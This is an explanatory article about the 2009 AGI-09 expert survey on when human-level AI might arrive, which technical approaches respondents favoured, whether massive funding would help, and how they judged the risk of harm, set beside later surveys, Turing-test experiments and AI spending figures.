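# The AGI-09 expert survey on approaches to human-level AI, funding and risk

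## Who was asked, and how the survey worked

In March 2009, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel gave a questionnaire about human-level artificial intelligence to 21 people at AGI-09, a research conference in Arlington, Virginia. They asked when it would arrive, which technical approaches would work, whether far more money would help, and whether the result could harm humanity. Most respondents expected a system that combines several techniques to do better than any single technique, and most doubted that a massive increase in funding would have a large effect. They disagreed widely about the risk of harm, and four of the 21 put the chance of a bad outcome above 60% no matter who built the machine.

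The three first published highlights of their results for general readers in h+ Magazine, as *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010). They then reported the results in *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), an article in the journal *Technological Forecasting & Social Change*.

### AGI as a specialty in 2009

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can handle the broad range of intellectual tasks that people can. Narrow AI does one kind of job, such as detecting fraud or trading shares. The founders of AI research in the 1950s wanted to build AGI, but by 2009 few researchers worked on it directly. Goertzel, Hitzler and Hutter (2009), in *Proceedings of the Second Conference on Artificial General Intelligence*, wrote that most of the field had worked for decades on specific, tightly constrained tasks because the original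 goal was so hard.

People who still wanted the original goal had trouble getting their work into the top conferences and journals. Marcus Hutter, an AI theorist who co-edited the proceedings, complained that these venues favoured extensions of established techniques and set a "high entry barrier" for more speculative work. The blog post *Forget AI, All The Cool Kids Work on AGI Now* (2009), which reports his remark, says about 100 researchers came to AGI-09, compared with 1,000 at AAAI 2008, a leading general AI conference. An attendee's post, *AGI 2009 Conference* (2009), also gives a figure of about 100.

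This was a small community with ties to the wider AI field and to industry. AGI-09's *Call For Papers* announced the meeting as "in cooperation with AAAI". In *Roadmap for Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2009) wrote that most participants came from universities, with a good number of start-up founders and independent researchers, and that Google, GE and AT&T were among the firms represented. Still, the participants thought of themselves as outsiders. Ben Goertzel wrote that several people at the 2011 conference, which drew more than 200, had noticed less of a "wild-eyed maverick feel" than before. The Foresight Institute's *Report on Fourth Conference on Artificial General Intelligence published* reproduces the passage.

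Ben Goertzel chaired AGI-09 and was trying to build an AGI with a design that combined several techniques. His father, Ted Goertzel, was a sociology professor at Rutgers University (Hachette Book Group, *Ted Goertzel*) and had run opinion surveys before, including a 1992 telephone poll on belief in conspiracy theories. Baum was a risk researcher with a background in environmental change. The Social Science Research Council lists him as a 2008 fellow in that area, and he later worked on AI at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. His background is probably why the questionnaire followed a model from climate science.

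### The questionnaire and its model

Baum (2010) says in *Artificial General Intelligence Research Page* that the three researchers adapted their survey from several earlier ones, in particular a 2006 study in which Granger Morgan, Peter Adams and David Keith asked climate scientists to judge how strongly aerosols, fine particles in the air, affect the Earth's energy balance. That study used expert elicitation, a structured way of asking specialists for their judgments, usually as probabilities, on a question that data cannot settle.

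In this method, the interviewer asks for the extremes first and the best estimate last. People who start from one number tend to adjust too little away from it, so an expert who began with a best guess would end up with a range that is too narrow. Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, gives the example of a colleague who has often driven to the airport and is asked how long the drive would take right now. The interviewer starts with the longest time he could expect, and he answers 45 minutes. Asked whether it has ever taken longer, he says it once took 60 and he missed his flight. Asked whether it could take longer still in normal traffic, he raises his maximum to perhaps 65. The interviewer presses him on the minimum in the same way, then asks for probabilities in between, such as the chance that the drive takes less than an hour (he says 0.98), before asking for his best estimate.

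Morgan, Dowlatabadi and colleagues write in *Best Practice Approaches for Characterizing, Communicating, and Incorporating Scientific Uncertainty*, a US government report on climate research, that a good protocol for such interviews typically takes many months to develop and test. Most of the detailed climate elicitations consisted of long face-to-face interviews, usually in the expert's office, which let the interviewer notice and clear up misunderstandings.

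They also explain why this kind of study reports each expert's answer separately. A pollster draws a random sample to estimate an average for a population. In an elicitation there may be no reason to trust the average, because one expert with an unusual view may be right and all the others wrong. Averaging can also produce a number that nobody believes. If half of a group puts the probability of some danger at 5% and the other half puts it at 85%, the mean is 45%, and a reader who saw only the mean would think the group was moderately worried rather than sharply divided. Morgan prefers to show the range of answers when experts start from different models of how the world works.

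Baum and the Goertzels charted each person's answers separately, under a number. Participant 1 is the same person in the charts of dates and harms, so a reader can compare one respondent's views across topics. For each milestone, they asked respondents for a best estimate of the date and for the dates matching 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% confidence.

The interviews were much less intensive than in the climate studies. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, describe the survey as "not anonymous, on paper". The researchers gave everyone a standard set of questions, then emailed each person tailored follow-ups. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, report that 18 of the 21 participants completed these. In the follow-ups, participants gave reasons that numbers alone would not have shown, and much of the survey's interesting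 material, apart from the dates, comes from written comments.

The paper forms allowed some confusion. AI Impacts, a research group that collects AI forecasts, notes in its account of the article, *AGI-09 Survey*, that Participant 17 seems to have meant something other than a 50% point by "best guess". An interviewer would probably have caught this. The lack of anonymity was a bigger departure from usual practice. In most elicitations, the organisers publish the experts' names but do not link them to particular answers, which reduces peer pressure, especially on extreme estimates. At AGI-09, respondents gave their names to a team that included the conference chair, whose technical preferences many of them must have known. This could have affected their answers, though nobody has shown that it did.

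### The 21 respondents

Eleven of the respondents worked in academia, all in AI or related fields: six PhD students, four faculty members and one visiting scholar. Three led research at independent AI organisations and three at information technology organisations. Two were researchers at major corporations. One was a senior administrator at a non-profit organisation and one was a software patent attorney. All but four said they were actively doing AI research.

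Goertzel and colleagues call the group "leading specialists" who had already given AGI significant thought. More than a quarter were still students, so the group was more junior than "leading" suggests, though in a field this young and small, a doctoral student may well have thought about AGI as hard as anyone.

### The questions and the four milestones

"Human-level AI" is a loose phrase, and the authors made it concrete with four milestones:

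- passing the Turing test, which a machine passes if people conversing with it in text cannot tell it from a human;
- solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil, a child of about nine;
- doing scientific work of Nobel Prize quality;
- exceeding human intelligence.

The median respondent gave AI a 50% chance of passing the Turing test by 2040. The other questions concerned:

- how the dates would change if AGI research received $100 billion a year;
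- whether the first AGIs would have a physical body, a virtual one or almost none;
- which of seven techniques, from neural networks to a large hand-coded store of knowledge, the first AGIs would rest on, or whether they would need an integrative design, meaning one architecture that combines several techniques;
- whether AGI would require quantum computing or hypercomputing (hypothetical machines able to compute what no ordinary computer can);
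- whether emulations of human brains would be conscious;
- how likely a "negative-to-humanity outcome" would be if the first AGI to pass the Turing test came from an open-source project, the US military or a profit-seeking company;
- how people could make human-level AGI safe and useful;
- the respondent's own field of expertise.

Most respondents did not see the milestones as steps of rising difficulty. They agreed that superhuman AI would come last, or at the same time as the others, but agreed on little else about the order. One thought Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine that thinks better than people would have to hide this to pass as human. Another made a similar point about faking human irrationality and emotion. A third thought the third-grade milestone might be reached first, because better language processing could get a program through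 the exam without giving it a child's intelligence.

People use the name "Turing test" for tests of very different difficulty, and some participants asked which version the authors meant. The authors told them to think of a one-hour conversation rather than a five-minute one, which a chatbot might pass by trickery, but did not specify the conversation's content. AI Impacts thinks they had ordinary social conversation in mind, partly because they wrote that one might expect Nobel-level science to take much longer. Müller and Bostrom instead read the authors as assuming that the Turing test captures all of human intelligent behaviour and nothing else.

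This ambiguity affects the answers about harm as well as the dates, because all three versions of the harm question assume an AGI that has passed the Turing test. Respondents who pictured a machine that could chat well for an hour were estimating the danger of a different machine from those who pictured a full match for the human mind. Some of the disagreement over harm may come from this difference, but the published accounts don't show how much.

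### Who the sample leaves out

Müller and Bostrom list the survey's response rate as unknown. About 100 people attended the conference and 21 answered, so the rate could be about a fifth if everyone was asked, or over four-fifths if only 25 were. By comparison, the largest survey of AI researchers in AI Impacts' table, from 2023, had 1,714 respondents but a response rate of only 15%. Even a low rate, if known, lets readers judge how much the people who didn't answer could have changed the results.

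The choice of venue is the more serious limit. The editors of the AGI-09 proceedings wrote of the "necessity – and feasibility" of returning to general intelligence, so nearly everyone who attended would already have agreed that AGI was possible. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) gives two reasons to expect optimism from AGI researchers: people who already believe in a project are more likely to join it, and people generally underestimate how long their own projects will take.

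Other surveys also indicate that people at AGI conferences expect human-level AI sooner than mainstream researchers do. At AI@50, a 2006 conference of mostly mainstream researchers, 41% of those polled thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would. That is a harder target than the Turing test, so the comparison with AGI-09 is rough. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked several groups the same questions, which allows a cleaner comparison. The median date for a 50% chance of AI that could do most human jobs was 2040 among people at AGI conferences and 2050 among the hundred most-cited AI authors. In 2018, Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that forecasts at a joint meeting that included the AGI conference were earlier and less uncertain than those at two mainstream conferences.

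The choice of respondents also affects the answers about method. In the poll by Müller and Bostrom, 46% of the AGI group named whole brain emulation (copying a human brain in software) as an approach likely to contribute, but none of the most-cited authors did. The AGI-09 answers about technical approaches therefore cannot show what AI researchers generally think.

An expert elicitation does not need a random sample, so 21 people is not unreasonably few. It does need, as Morgan and colleagues put it, experts from "all the relevant disciplines and schools of thought". The AGI-09 respondents came from one school, though they disagreed among themselves. Their answers can therefore show that opinion ranged at least as widely as theirs did, but the percentages, and phrases such as "most respondents", describe only 21 people who attended this conference and agreed to fill in a form.

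A good reason to survey these researchers, despite the risk of bias, is that they knew the subject best. In 2009 hardly anyone else was trying to build general AI, and AI Impacts, after setting out the reasons for bias, grants that AGI researchers probably had the most relevant expertise. Polling specialists in speech recognition or chess programs instead would have meant less enthusiasm among respondents but also less knowledge. How much that knowledge helps depends on the question. Morgan warns that people can know a great deal about a topic and still have little basis for predicting it, especially where human behaviour decides the outcome. Years spent building such systems should help somewhat in judging which designs are promising, but much less in predicting what an army or a company would do with a finished one.

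## Which technical approaches the respondents favoured

The respondents knew more about AGI designs than about any other topic in the survey, and they came closest to agreeing on this one. The questionnaire offered eight options for what the first AGIs might be based on. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin had already sorted AGI projects in a similar way, and their earlier book chapter, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, gave examples of most of these types.

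- **Formal neural networks** are programs made of many simple connected units, loosely like nerve cells, that learn by changing the strength of their connections.
- **Probability theory** gives a program a way to hold beliefs with different degrees of confidence and update them as evidence comes in.
- **Uncertain logic** lets a program reason from statements that are only partly true or partly supported. Pei Wang's NARS system does this with its own rules instead of probabilities.
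- **Evolutionary learning** means generating many candidate programs, keeping the ones that perform best, varying them and repeating.
- **A large hand-coded knowledge base** is a store of facts that people write in. In the best-known example, Cyc, which began in the mid-1980s, trained staff type in common sense in logical notation.
- **Mathematical theory** starts from a formal definition of intelligence and derives a method from it. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is provably general but impractical to run, so researchers look for workable approximations.
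- **Nonlinear dynamical systems** have parts that feed back on one another, so that small changes can have large effects. Researchers who take this approach try to explain thought as patterns in such a system.
- **An integrative design** combines several of the above.

### The answers

According to AI Impacts, a strong majority of respondents thought integrative designs were more likely than narrow techniques to contribute critically to human-level AI. In the abstract of the journal article, Baum and colleagues say only that "a majority" favoured integration. Goertzel and colleagues wrote in their magazine summary that no single technique had strong support from more than a few respondents, though probability theory did best. Neither AI Impacts nor the magazine summary gives the number of respondents who held these views.

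A few respondents were very optimistic about robotics and thought it could lead to AGI fairly soon. The rest thought AGI probably did not need robotics. The researchers also asked about quantum computing, hypercomputing and emulation of the human brain, but the published summaries give no results for these questions.

### How much the majority agreed on

This majority shows less agreement than it seems to, because the integrative option is compatible with all the others. Two people who agree on very little about what to build can both choose it. One might think neural networks will do nearly everything, with a little logic added, while the other would build the whole system around logic and use a neural network only to process images.

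Even researchers who want to combine techniques disagree about how to do it. Pennachin and Goertzel thought it "not workable" to build a separate module for each technique and connect them, because the techniques differ in too many ways. They wanted a single way of representing knowledge for the whole system, with each technique reworked to fit. When they tried this in their system, Novamente, they found they had to reinvent most of the ideas. A respondent who pictured connected modules would have given the same survey answer as one who agreed with Pennachin and Goertzel.

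People read such labels differently. For example, in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, a collection of remarks from people who answered Müller and Bostrom's later questionnaire, one respondent wanted "an overlay of techniques, encompassing logic, swarms AND evolution" but did not tick "integrated cognitive architectures" because that phrase suggested something else.

Ben Goertzel's role is another reason for caution. He chaired the conference and was building OpenCog, an open-source integrative system that grew out of Novamente, so people who liked this approach had more reason to attend. Still, interest in combining techniques went beyond his projects. According to The Kurzweil Library's *The Future of Machine Intelligence* (2009), the conference's best-paper prize went to four researchers at the University of Bamberg who had combined evolutionary learning with analytical learning.

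There was also a good technical case for combining methods. By 2009 researchers had developed several single techniques extensively, and each had run into limits. Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of events and the probabilities that link them, worked well in many narrow fields, but they needed a reasonably accurate model of those probabilities, which was very difficult to learn from data. Cyc had produced a useful database, but its developers had no systematic programme for turning it into an independent, creative intelligence. Evolutionary learning had not led to an ambitious AGI project of its own, though several projects used it as a component. Pennachin and Goertzel argued that if each technique captures one aspect of the mind especially well, it makes sense to build a system from several. They thought designers should plan for this from the start, because the best way to build an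 ability on its own is often very different from the best way to build it as part of a larger system.

Several respondents also argued that well-funded projects following a single paradigm had failed in the past, including Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems project. But Pennachin and Goertzel described the same project as an attempt to "put all the pieces together" that failed for lack of a theory of mind, and complained that other AI researchers had taken it as evidence against integration. A failure that can be cited against both using a single technique and combining several is not strong evidence against either.

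### Two later polls

Two later polls asked related questions, and neither found such a clear preference for integration. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports a poll taken in January 2011 at a conference held by Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. It received 35 anonymous responses, a response rate of about 41%. One question asked how similar the first human-level machine intelligence would be to the human brain. Of the 32 people who answered, 8 expected something extremely close to biology, such as a brain emulation, 12 expected a design substantially inspired by the brain, and 12 expected something completely artificial, as different from a brain as a plane is from a bird. This result is statistically indistinguishable from an even split.

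Sandberg and Bostrom contrasted this flat result with the strong preference for integration at AGI-09, while noting that the earlier survey had listed more methods. But the two questions are about different things, since an integrative design can borrow heavily from the brain or not at all. Someone who favoured integration could therefore have given either of the last two answers.

The poll that Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013 is a closer match. They contacted about 550 people in four groups and received 170 replies. The groups were participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in AGI conferences, members of the Greek AI association, and the hundred most-cited AI authors. Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most to machines able to do most human jobs, and let respondents choose any number of the 17 answers. Cognitive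 science came first with 47.9%. Integrated cognitive architectures and algorithms from computational neuroscience each got 42.0%, just ahead of neural networks.

The table compares the AGI-09 answers with the nearest options in the later poll. Hand-coded knowledge bases and nonlinear dynamical systems had no close counterpart in that poll.

| AGI-09 | Strong support at AGI-09 | Nearest option in 2012–13 | Share choosing it |
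|---|---|---|---|
| Integrative design | Strong majority | Integrated cognitive architectures | 42.0% |
| Probability theory | A few, the most for any one technique | Bayesian nets | 2.6% |
| Formal neural networks | A few at most | Artificial neural networks | 39.6% |
| Evolutionary learning | A few at most | Evolutionary algorithms or systems | 29.0% |
| Uncertain logic | A few at most | Logic-based systems | 21.3% |
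| Mathematical theory | A few at most | Algorithmic complexity theory | 20.7% |
| Robotics | A few | Robotics | 4.1% |

Wording probably explains a lot of these differences. Robotics got 4.1%, but "embodied systems", a closely related idea, got 34.9%. Bayesian networks are only one tool of probability theory, so their low score does not mean that few respondents valued probability. Müller and Bostrom called the particular options "not of much significance" and used the question partly to get respondents thinking about what human-level AI involves before estimating a date.

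The later poll supports a weaker version of the AGI-09 result. The percentages for all 17 answers add up to about 474, so the average respondent chose between four and five of them, and most people were evidently not relying on one technique. Some wanted to combine approaches, including David Weinbaum, who commented that "no single discipline or approach" would lead to human-level AI. Others may have been unsure which would work. The AGI group did not favour integrated architectures significantly more than the other three groups did, which makes it less likely that the AGI-09 majority came only from the choice of conference.

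### Neural networks and the Turing test

The systems that have since passed versions of the Turing test are large language models, which are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text and then on feedback on their answers. Few respondents in 2009 would have expected this, given how few strongly supported neural networks.

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) followed Turing's original set-up. An interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time, for up to five minutes, then decided which one was human. If interrogators could not tell the difference, they would pick the machine 50% of the time. Over about a thousand games, they picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time and LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time. They picked ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, only 23% of the time, so they were not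 guessing. The median AGI-09 respondent gave AI an even chance of passing by about 2040, some 15 years after Jones and Bergen first released results in 2025.

Jones and Bergen told the models to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. When the prompt left out this character and mainly told the models to convince the interrogator that they were human, GPT-4.5's score fell to 36% and LLaMa's to 38%.

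Five minutes is much shorter than the hour-long conversation that the AGI-09 researchers suggested when participants asked which version of the test to consider. Jones and Bergen repeated their experiment with 15-minute games, and interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time. They left hour-long tests to future work. In Segersven and Henttonen's *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), 36 people in Finland questioned a person and ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish, in games that lasted from 30 to 100 minutes. Segersven and Henttonen expected the judges to identify the model, because models have much less Finnish than English to learn from, but 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. Many judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, but only two of the 23 judgments that relied on it were correct.

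Although these games were long, the median judge asked only five questions. With 36 judges, the experiment could also easily have missed a modest ability to tell the model from a human. It is good evidence that a model can get through a slow, careful exchange, but a full hour of quick conversation would be a harder test. A spoken test is harder still, though the AGI-09 question was about text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a preliminary spoken version in English and Chinese, judges took real English speakers for human 87% of the time and took no machine for human more than 38% of the time.

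For this milestone, at least, the respondents who thought robotics unnecessary were right. Pennachin and Goertzel had thought it unreasonable to expect a program without a human-like body to talk like a person about ageing or having the flu, but Jones and Bergen found that questions about human experiences were among the least effective ways to identify a machine, perhaps because people have written so much about those experiences. However, Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers in which a language model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear.

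How much we can learn from this about the route to human-level AI depends on what the Turing test measures. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) describes three camps: people who think language models have passed the test and so show signs of intelligence, people who think they have passed without being intelligent, and people who deny that they have passed. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test now measures how humanlike a machine seems. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen points out that AI can already answer many questions faster and more accurately than people, and says that the models won by making human mistakes. One AGI-09 respondent had similarly predicted that a machine would have to hide its mental superiority to pass.

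### Whether today's models are integrative

If a modern AI system is just a large neural network, most respondents backed the wrong option. That description seems fair for the models in Jones and Bergen's Turing tests, which worked only from a prompt and the conversation so far. It less clearly fits systems that also use search engines, calculators or programs that check proofs.

These systems are arguably integrative because they fit the questionnaire's wording, a design "combining multiple paradigms". A proof checker applies formal logic, and the neural network assigns a probability to each possible next word. Some systems also generate many candidate answers and keep the best. A respondent who expected human-level AI to mix learning, probability and logic could reasonably say they had such systems in mind.

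The argument against calling language models with tools integrative is that they rely mainly on one technique. The neural network decides when to use a tool and how to interpret the result, and a developer can swap one calculator for another without redesigning anything. These systems also lack the shared representation of knowledge that Pennachin and Goertzel wanted, because the network and its tools exchange text but the tools cannot use what the network has learned. Even if text counts as a shared representation, nobody had to redesign the calculator to make it work with a language model. If these systems are not integrative in Pennachin and Goertzel's sense, their success is evidence that connecting very different modules is more workable than the two thought.

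On balance, the narrower idea of integration has done badly so far. The looser idea has held up, but almost any successful system would have fitted it.

The neural projects in Pennachin and Goertzel's chapter mostly aimed to combine specialised networks, some of them based on particular brain regions. None trained one enormous network on text, so it would be unfair to say that the respondents considered today's models and rejected them. Pennachin and Goertzel also allowed that AGI might come from methods "totally unrelated to those described here".

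### Whether scaling is enough

Researchers still disagree about whether larger versions of current systems, with more data and computing power, will lead to AGI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed researchers on this for a report on the future of the field and received 475 responses, 67% of them from academics and 19% from people in companies (AAAI, 2025). The news site The Decoder reported that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. 60% thought that at least half of the methods needed for human-like reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning that they use explicit rules and logic.

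This looks a lot like the AGI-09 majority's view, in a much larger and more mainstream group. But the respondents answered before March 2025, so they had not seen GPT-5 or any later model. Most were academics, who usually have less experience training the largest models than company researchers, but also less money at stake in scaling.

The question has the same weakness as the one at AGI-09, because it is unclear what counts as a current approach. Two researchers could both expect the first AGI to be a large language model with a proof checker and a long-term memory, but one might call this scaling and answer "likely", while the other might call it a new design and answer "unlikely".

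## Whether much more money would speed progress

Training larger models takes a great deal of money. To gauge the effect of funding, the survey's organizers asked respondents to estimate when AI would reach each milestone, once under existing funding and once assuming that AGI research received $100 billion a year, an enormous sum for such a small field.

According to AI Impacts, assuming much more funding moved respondents' predicted dates by only a few years. Goertzel and colleagues wrote that most respondents doubted a massive increase would have a big payoff, and that several thought it would slow the work down.

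A typing error complicates this result. AI Impacts notes that some forms gave the sum as $1 billion instead of $100 billion, but does not say how many forms had the error or how those respondents answered. Each respondent's two dates can still be compared, but the overall shift combines answers about both sums. If $100 billion would speed progress more than $1 billion, the overall shift understates the effect of the larger sum. The error may not matter much, because $1 billion a year would also have transformed the field in 2009. Respondents who thought AGI mainly needed new ideas would probably have given similar dates for either amount.

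"A few years" can also be a large effect. In a chart by Goertzel and colleagues, 42% of respondents expected a machine to pass the Turing test within ten to twenty years without new funding. Shortening a 12-year wait to nine years would mean a third more progress each year.

### Why respondents doubted that money would help

Many respondents thought AGI depended on theoretical breakthroughs, which a few capable and dedicated people could make without a large budget. One wrote that it "requires more theoretical study than real investment". That is plausible for a time when no one yet knew which design would work. But theorists need salaries, and funding more of them should improve the odds that one has the right idea.

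Another respondent thought the tools were the bottleneck, because engineers use each generation of tools to build the next, and even a crash programme would have to wait for the tools to mature.

Others expected more money to do damage. They thought scholars would turn to administration and to getting rich, and that in the long run the field would become more corrupt and less tolerant of dissent. AGI researchers already felt that mainstream AI had little room for them, so they had reason to fear a huge programme run by someone else.

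Many also feared that funders would back the wrong projects, as with the Fifth Generation project. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched it in 1982 to build a new kind of computer for AI. The engineers chose logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules and the machine derives conclusions from them, and hardware with many processors working in parallel. They built working machines, but ordinary workstations and processors improved so fast that they overtook the specialised hardware, and the project failed commercially.

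The project is a good example of the danger of betting on one approach, but it is weak evidence about the effect of massive funding. It cost about $320 million in total between 1982 and 1994, while the hypothetical funding in the survey question was more than 300 times that amount every year.

Several respondents recommended giving modest sums to many groups with different approaches instead of paying for one "Manhattan Project". This makes sense if nobody knows which approach will work, but every group might then get too little money to test an idea that only works on a large scale.

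These reasons have different implications for a funder. If AGI lacked only theory, well-chosen grants would help little more than badly chosen ones, but if the problem was funders' poor judgment, more money could help a lot if it were allocated well. Respondents who held either view could have given the same small shift in dates, so the shift doesn't show which view they held.

### One respondent's budget

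One respondent clearly thought that well-spent money would help. Goertzel and colleagues had quoted him anonymously in their magazine summary, and in April 2010 he published his own estimate on his blog. He called the $100 billion "a little rich", though he understood that the researchers wanted to know how fast AGI would come if money were almost no obstacle.

He thought AGI would take ten years and well under $500 million with the right people in charge. A government would struggle to identify those people, so he proposed starting several teams on $10–30 million each and moving money towards the ones with the most promising results. He thought this would cost $2–4 billion over ten years and would almost certainly succeed. On his figures, not knowing whom to fund makes AGI at least four times as expensive. His figures exclude what others would spend anyway on electronics, computer science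 and narrow AI.

His plan would have cost $200–400 million a year, which fits within even the mistyped budget of $1 billion. No government tried it, so his confidence in it remains untested. In his post, he found $100 billion excessive but still believed that AGI research badly needed more money.

### Whether the scepticism was sincere

Goertzel and colleagues argued that the respondents' doubts were "very likely sincere", since these were the people who would benefit most from more funding and they were speaking against their own interests.

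It is less clear that these respondents were doing so. A $100 billion-a-year programme would probably have gone mostly to large companies, defence contractors and leading universities. The respondents included PhD students and heads of small independent organisations, and many respondents feared the money would go to the wrong places. Modest grants to many groups would have suited them much better. Ben Goertzel estimated in 2010 that his own project needed about $25 million over five years, which is within the range the blogger proposed for each team's starting grant.

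They were probably still sincere. No funder was waiting for the results, so nobody had much to gain by misstating their views, and a boom on that scale would have created jobs for almost anyone who had worked on AGI. But sincere people can be biased, and a researcher who has a small team and an ambitious theory can easily come to believe that the field needs teams like that.

### What later surveys found

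In a related question, AI Impacts later asked researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences to estimate how much less progress AI would have made over the past decade with less of various inputs. The table gives the median answers from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* and *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

| Imagined change | Progress lost, 2016 survey | Progress lost, 2022 survey |
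|---|---|---|
| Half the funding | 40% | 35% |
| Hardware costs fall 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 50% | 60% |
| Half the progress in algorithms | 50% | 50% |
| Half the work on training data | 40% | 50% |
| Half the researcher effort | 30% | 25% |

These researchers thought money mattered, but that halving it would have reduced progress by less than half. This is compatible with the AGI-09 answers, because losing half of a budget differs greatly from multiplying it many times over, and each extra dollar may achieve less as the total grows.

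The answers about hardware partly support the respondent who said that tools need time. In both surveys, the median researcher thought that slower falls in hardware costs would have done more harm than halving AI funding. Chip makers lowered those costs over decades for many kinds of customers, and an AGI programme could not simply have bought the same improvement in 2009.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues repeated the question in a much larger 2023 survey (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Respondents again rated hardware costs as the most important input, but thought all five had contributed substantially. Opinions varied widely, and so many people answered 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues suspected some had misunderstood the question.

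### What companies have spent since

Spending on AI has now passed the survey's hypothetical budget. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) adds up the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, which goes largely on data centres and their chips. The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, or roughly $100 billion every seven weeks.

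Not all of this spending goes to AGI research. Many data centres serve paying customers, and Amazon's total also covers warehouses. But the figures leave out researchers' salaries and spending by every other company. If even a seventh of the four companies' spending went on developing better AI, it would match the survey's figure of $100 billion a year, before adjusting for inflation.

Most of this money came too late to explain the Turing test results. The two most successful models in Jones and Bergen's original games existed by early 2025. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024, around a third of what they plan to spend in 2026. Spending probably also rose because earlier models had worked, so progress led to more spending as well as the other way around.

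The money also comes with conditions that a government grant might not have. InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes companies borrowing and issuing shares to pay for data centres while investors ask when profits will come. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost almost $500 billion in market value after its October results. Investors can therefore punish spending they think is wasteful, though they judge it by profits rather than progress towards AGI.

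### Computing power or better ideas

Much of the new money buys computing power. If progress came mainly from ideas that needed little computing, the respondents' scepticism would seem justified. An earlier study estimated that better methods cut the computing needed to train a language model to a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated where this gain came from. They changed one component of a small language model at a time and measured how much computing the model needed to reach the same score. Together, the improvements they tested made training less than ten times more efficient. Even with generous allowances for better data and other changes they had not tested, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain for small models.

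Gundlach and colleagues then compared two neural network designs at several sizes. The LSTM was a standard design for text before 2017. The transformer replaced it and is the basis of today's language models. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computing to reach a modest score, and only 1/29 to reach a better score, which takes more computing for either design. When they extended this trend to the training budgets of 2023, the projected advantage was about 350-fold.

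The transformer and a better rule for dividing computing between model size and the amount of training text together accounted for 88% of the explained gains, measured on a logarithmic scale. The respondents who expected a few breakthroughs to matter most were therefore partly right. But the transformer was far more useful to developers who could afford huge training runs. Its value would also have been hard to recognise without such runs, because an idea that works best at scale may look unremarkable in a small experiment.

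The figures for 2023 are extrapolated from very small models. The largest had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns, whereas LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion. Gundlach and colleagues estimated the total gain at 3,360, well short of 22,000. They left out newer methods that train models to reason at length before answering, so their results may not describe the most recent progress.

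Other research is mixed. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), an analysis of 809 models released from 2022 to 2025, finds that scale mainly drove performance among the most advanced models. Differences between companies' own techniques explained 14–18% of the variation in performance. Among smaller models, technique mattered a great deal, and some developers used computing up to 61 times more efficiently than others. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses another method and finds much faster algorithmic progress than earlier central estimates. Such estimates are uncertain because developers tend to adopt new methods and increase computing at the same time.

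### What this history can test

Baum and colleagues reported that respondents were especially sceptical of massive funding "if it is concentrated in relatively few approaches". Companies have since concentrated their spending on large neural networks, with far better results than that scepticism would suggest. Concentrated spending can work once there is a method that improves with scale.

In 2009 nobody had such a method for language. The transformer was eight years away, computing cost much more, and few respondents strongly favoured neural networks. Funders with $100 billion a year might have found a good design sooner, or spent the money on a larger version of the Fifth Generation project. We cannot tell which from the spending of the 2020s. Nor can we tell how well many modest grants would have worked, since no one tried that on a comparable scale.

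The blogger's plan would have combined the two strategies by funding many small teams at first and later giving more money to the most successful. Its weak point would have been the early decisions about which teams to drop, because a method whose main advantage appears at scale could have lost its funding before that advantage showed.

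## Whether human-level AI would be harmful, and what the disagreement means

Private companies now pay for most of the largest AI projects, but in 2009 it was much less clear who would build the first AGI. Baum and the Goertzels therefore asked respondents to estimate the probability of a "negative-to-humanity outcome" in each of three scenarios, where the developer was an open-source project, the US military or a profit-seeking company.

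AI Impacts describes the question as being about a "strongly" negative outcome, but the caption of the chart in the journal article omits that word. Either way, respondents had to decide for themselves whether mass unemployment would count, or only something closer to extinction. The published wording also sets no deadline, so harm that came decades after the AI was built could count.

### The answers

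Goertzel and colleagues wrote that opinions "diverged wildly" on whether human-level AI would be harmful. Four respondents put the chance of a negative outcome above 60% in all three scenarios. Only four gave the same figure for every scenario, and they do not say whether these were the same four. The other respondents thought the risk depended on the developer but disagreed about which was the most dangerous. There is no published count of how many chose each one.

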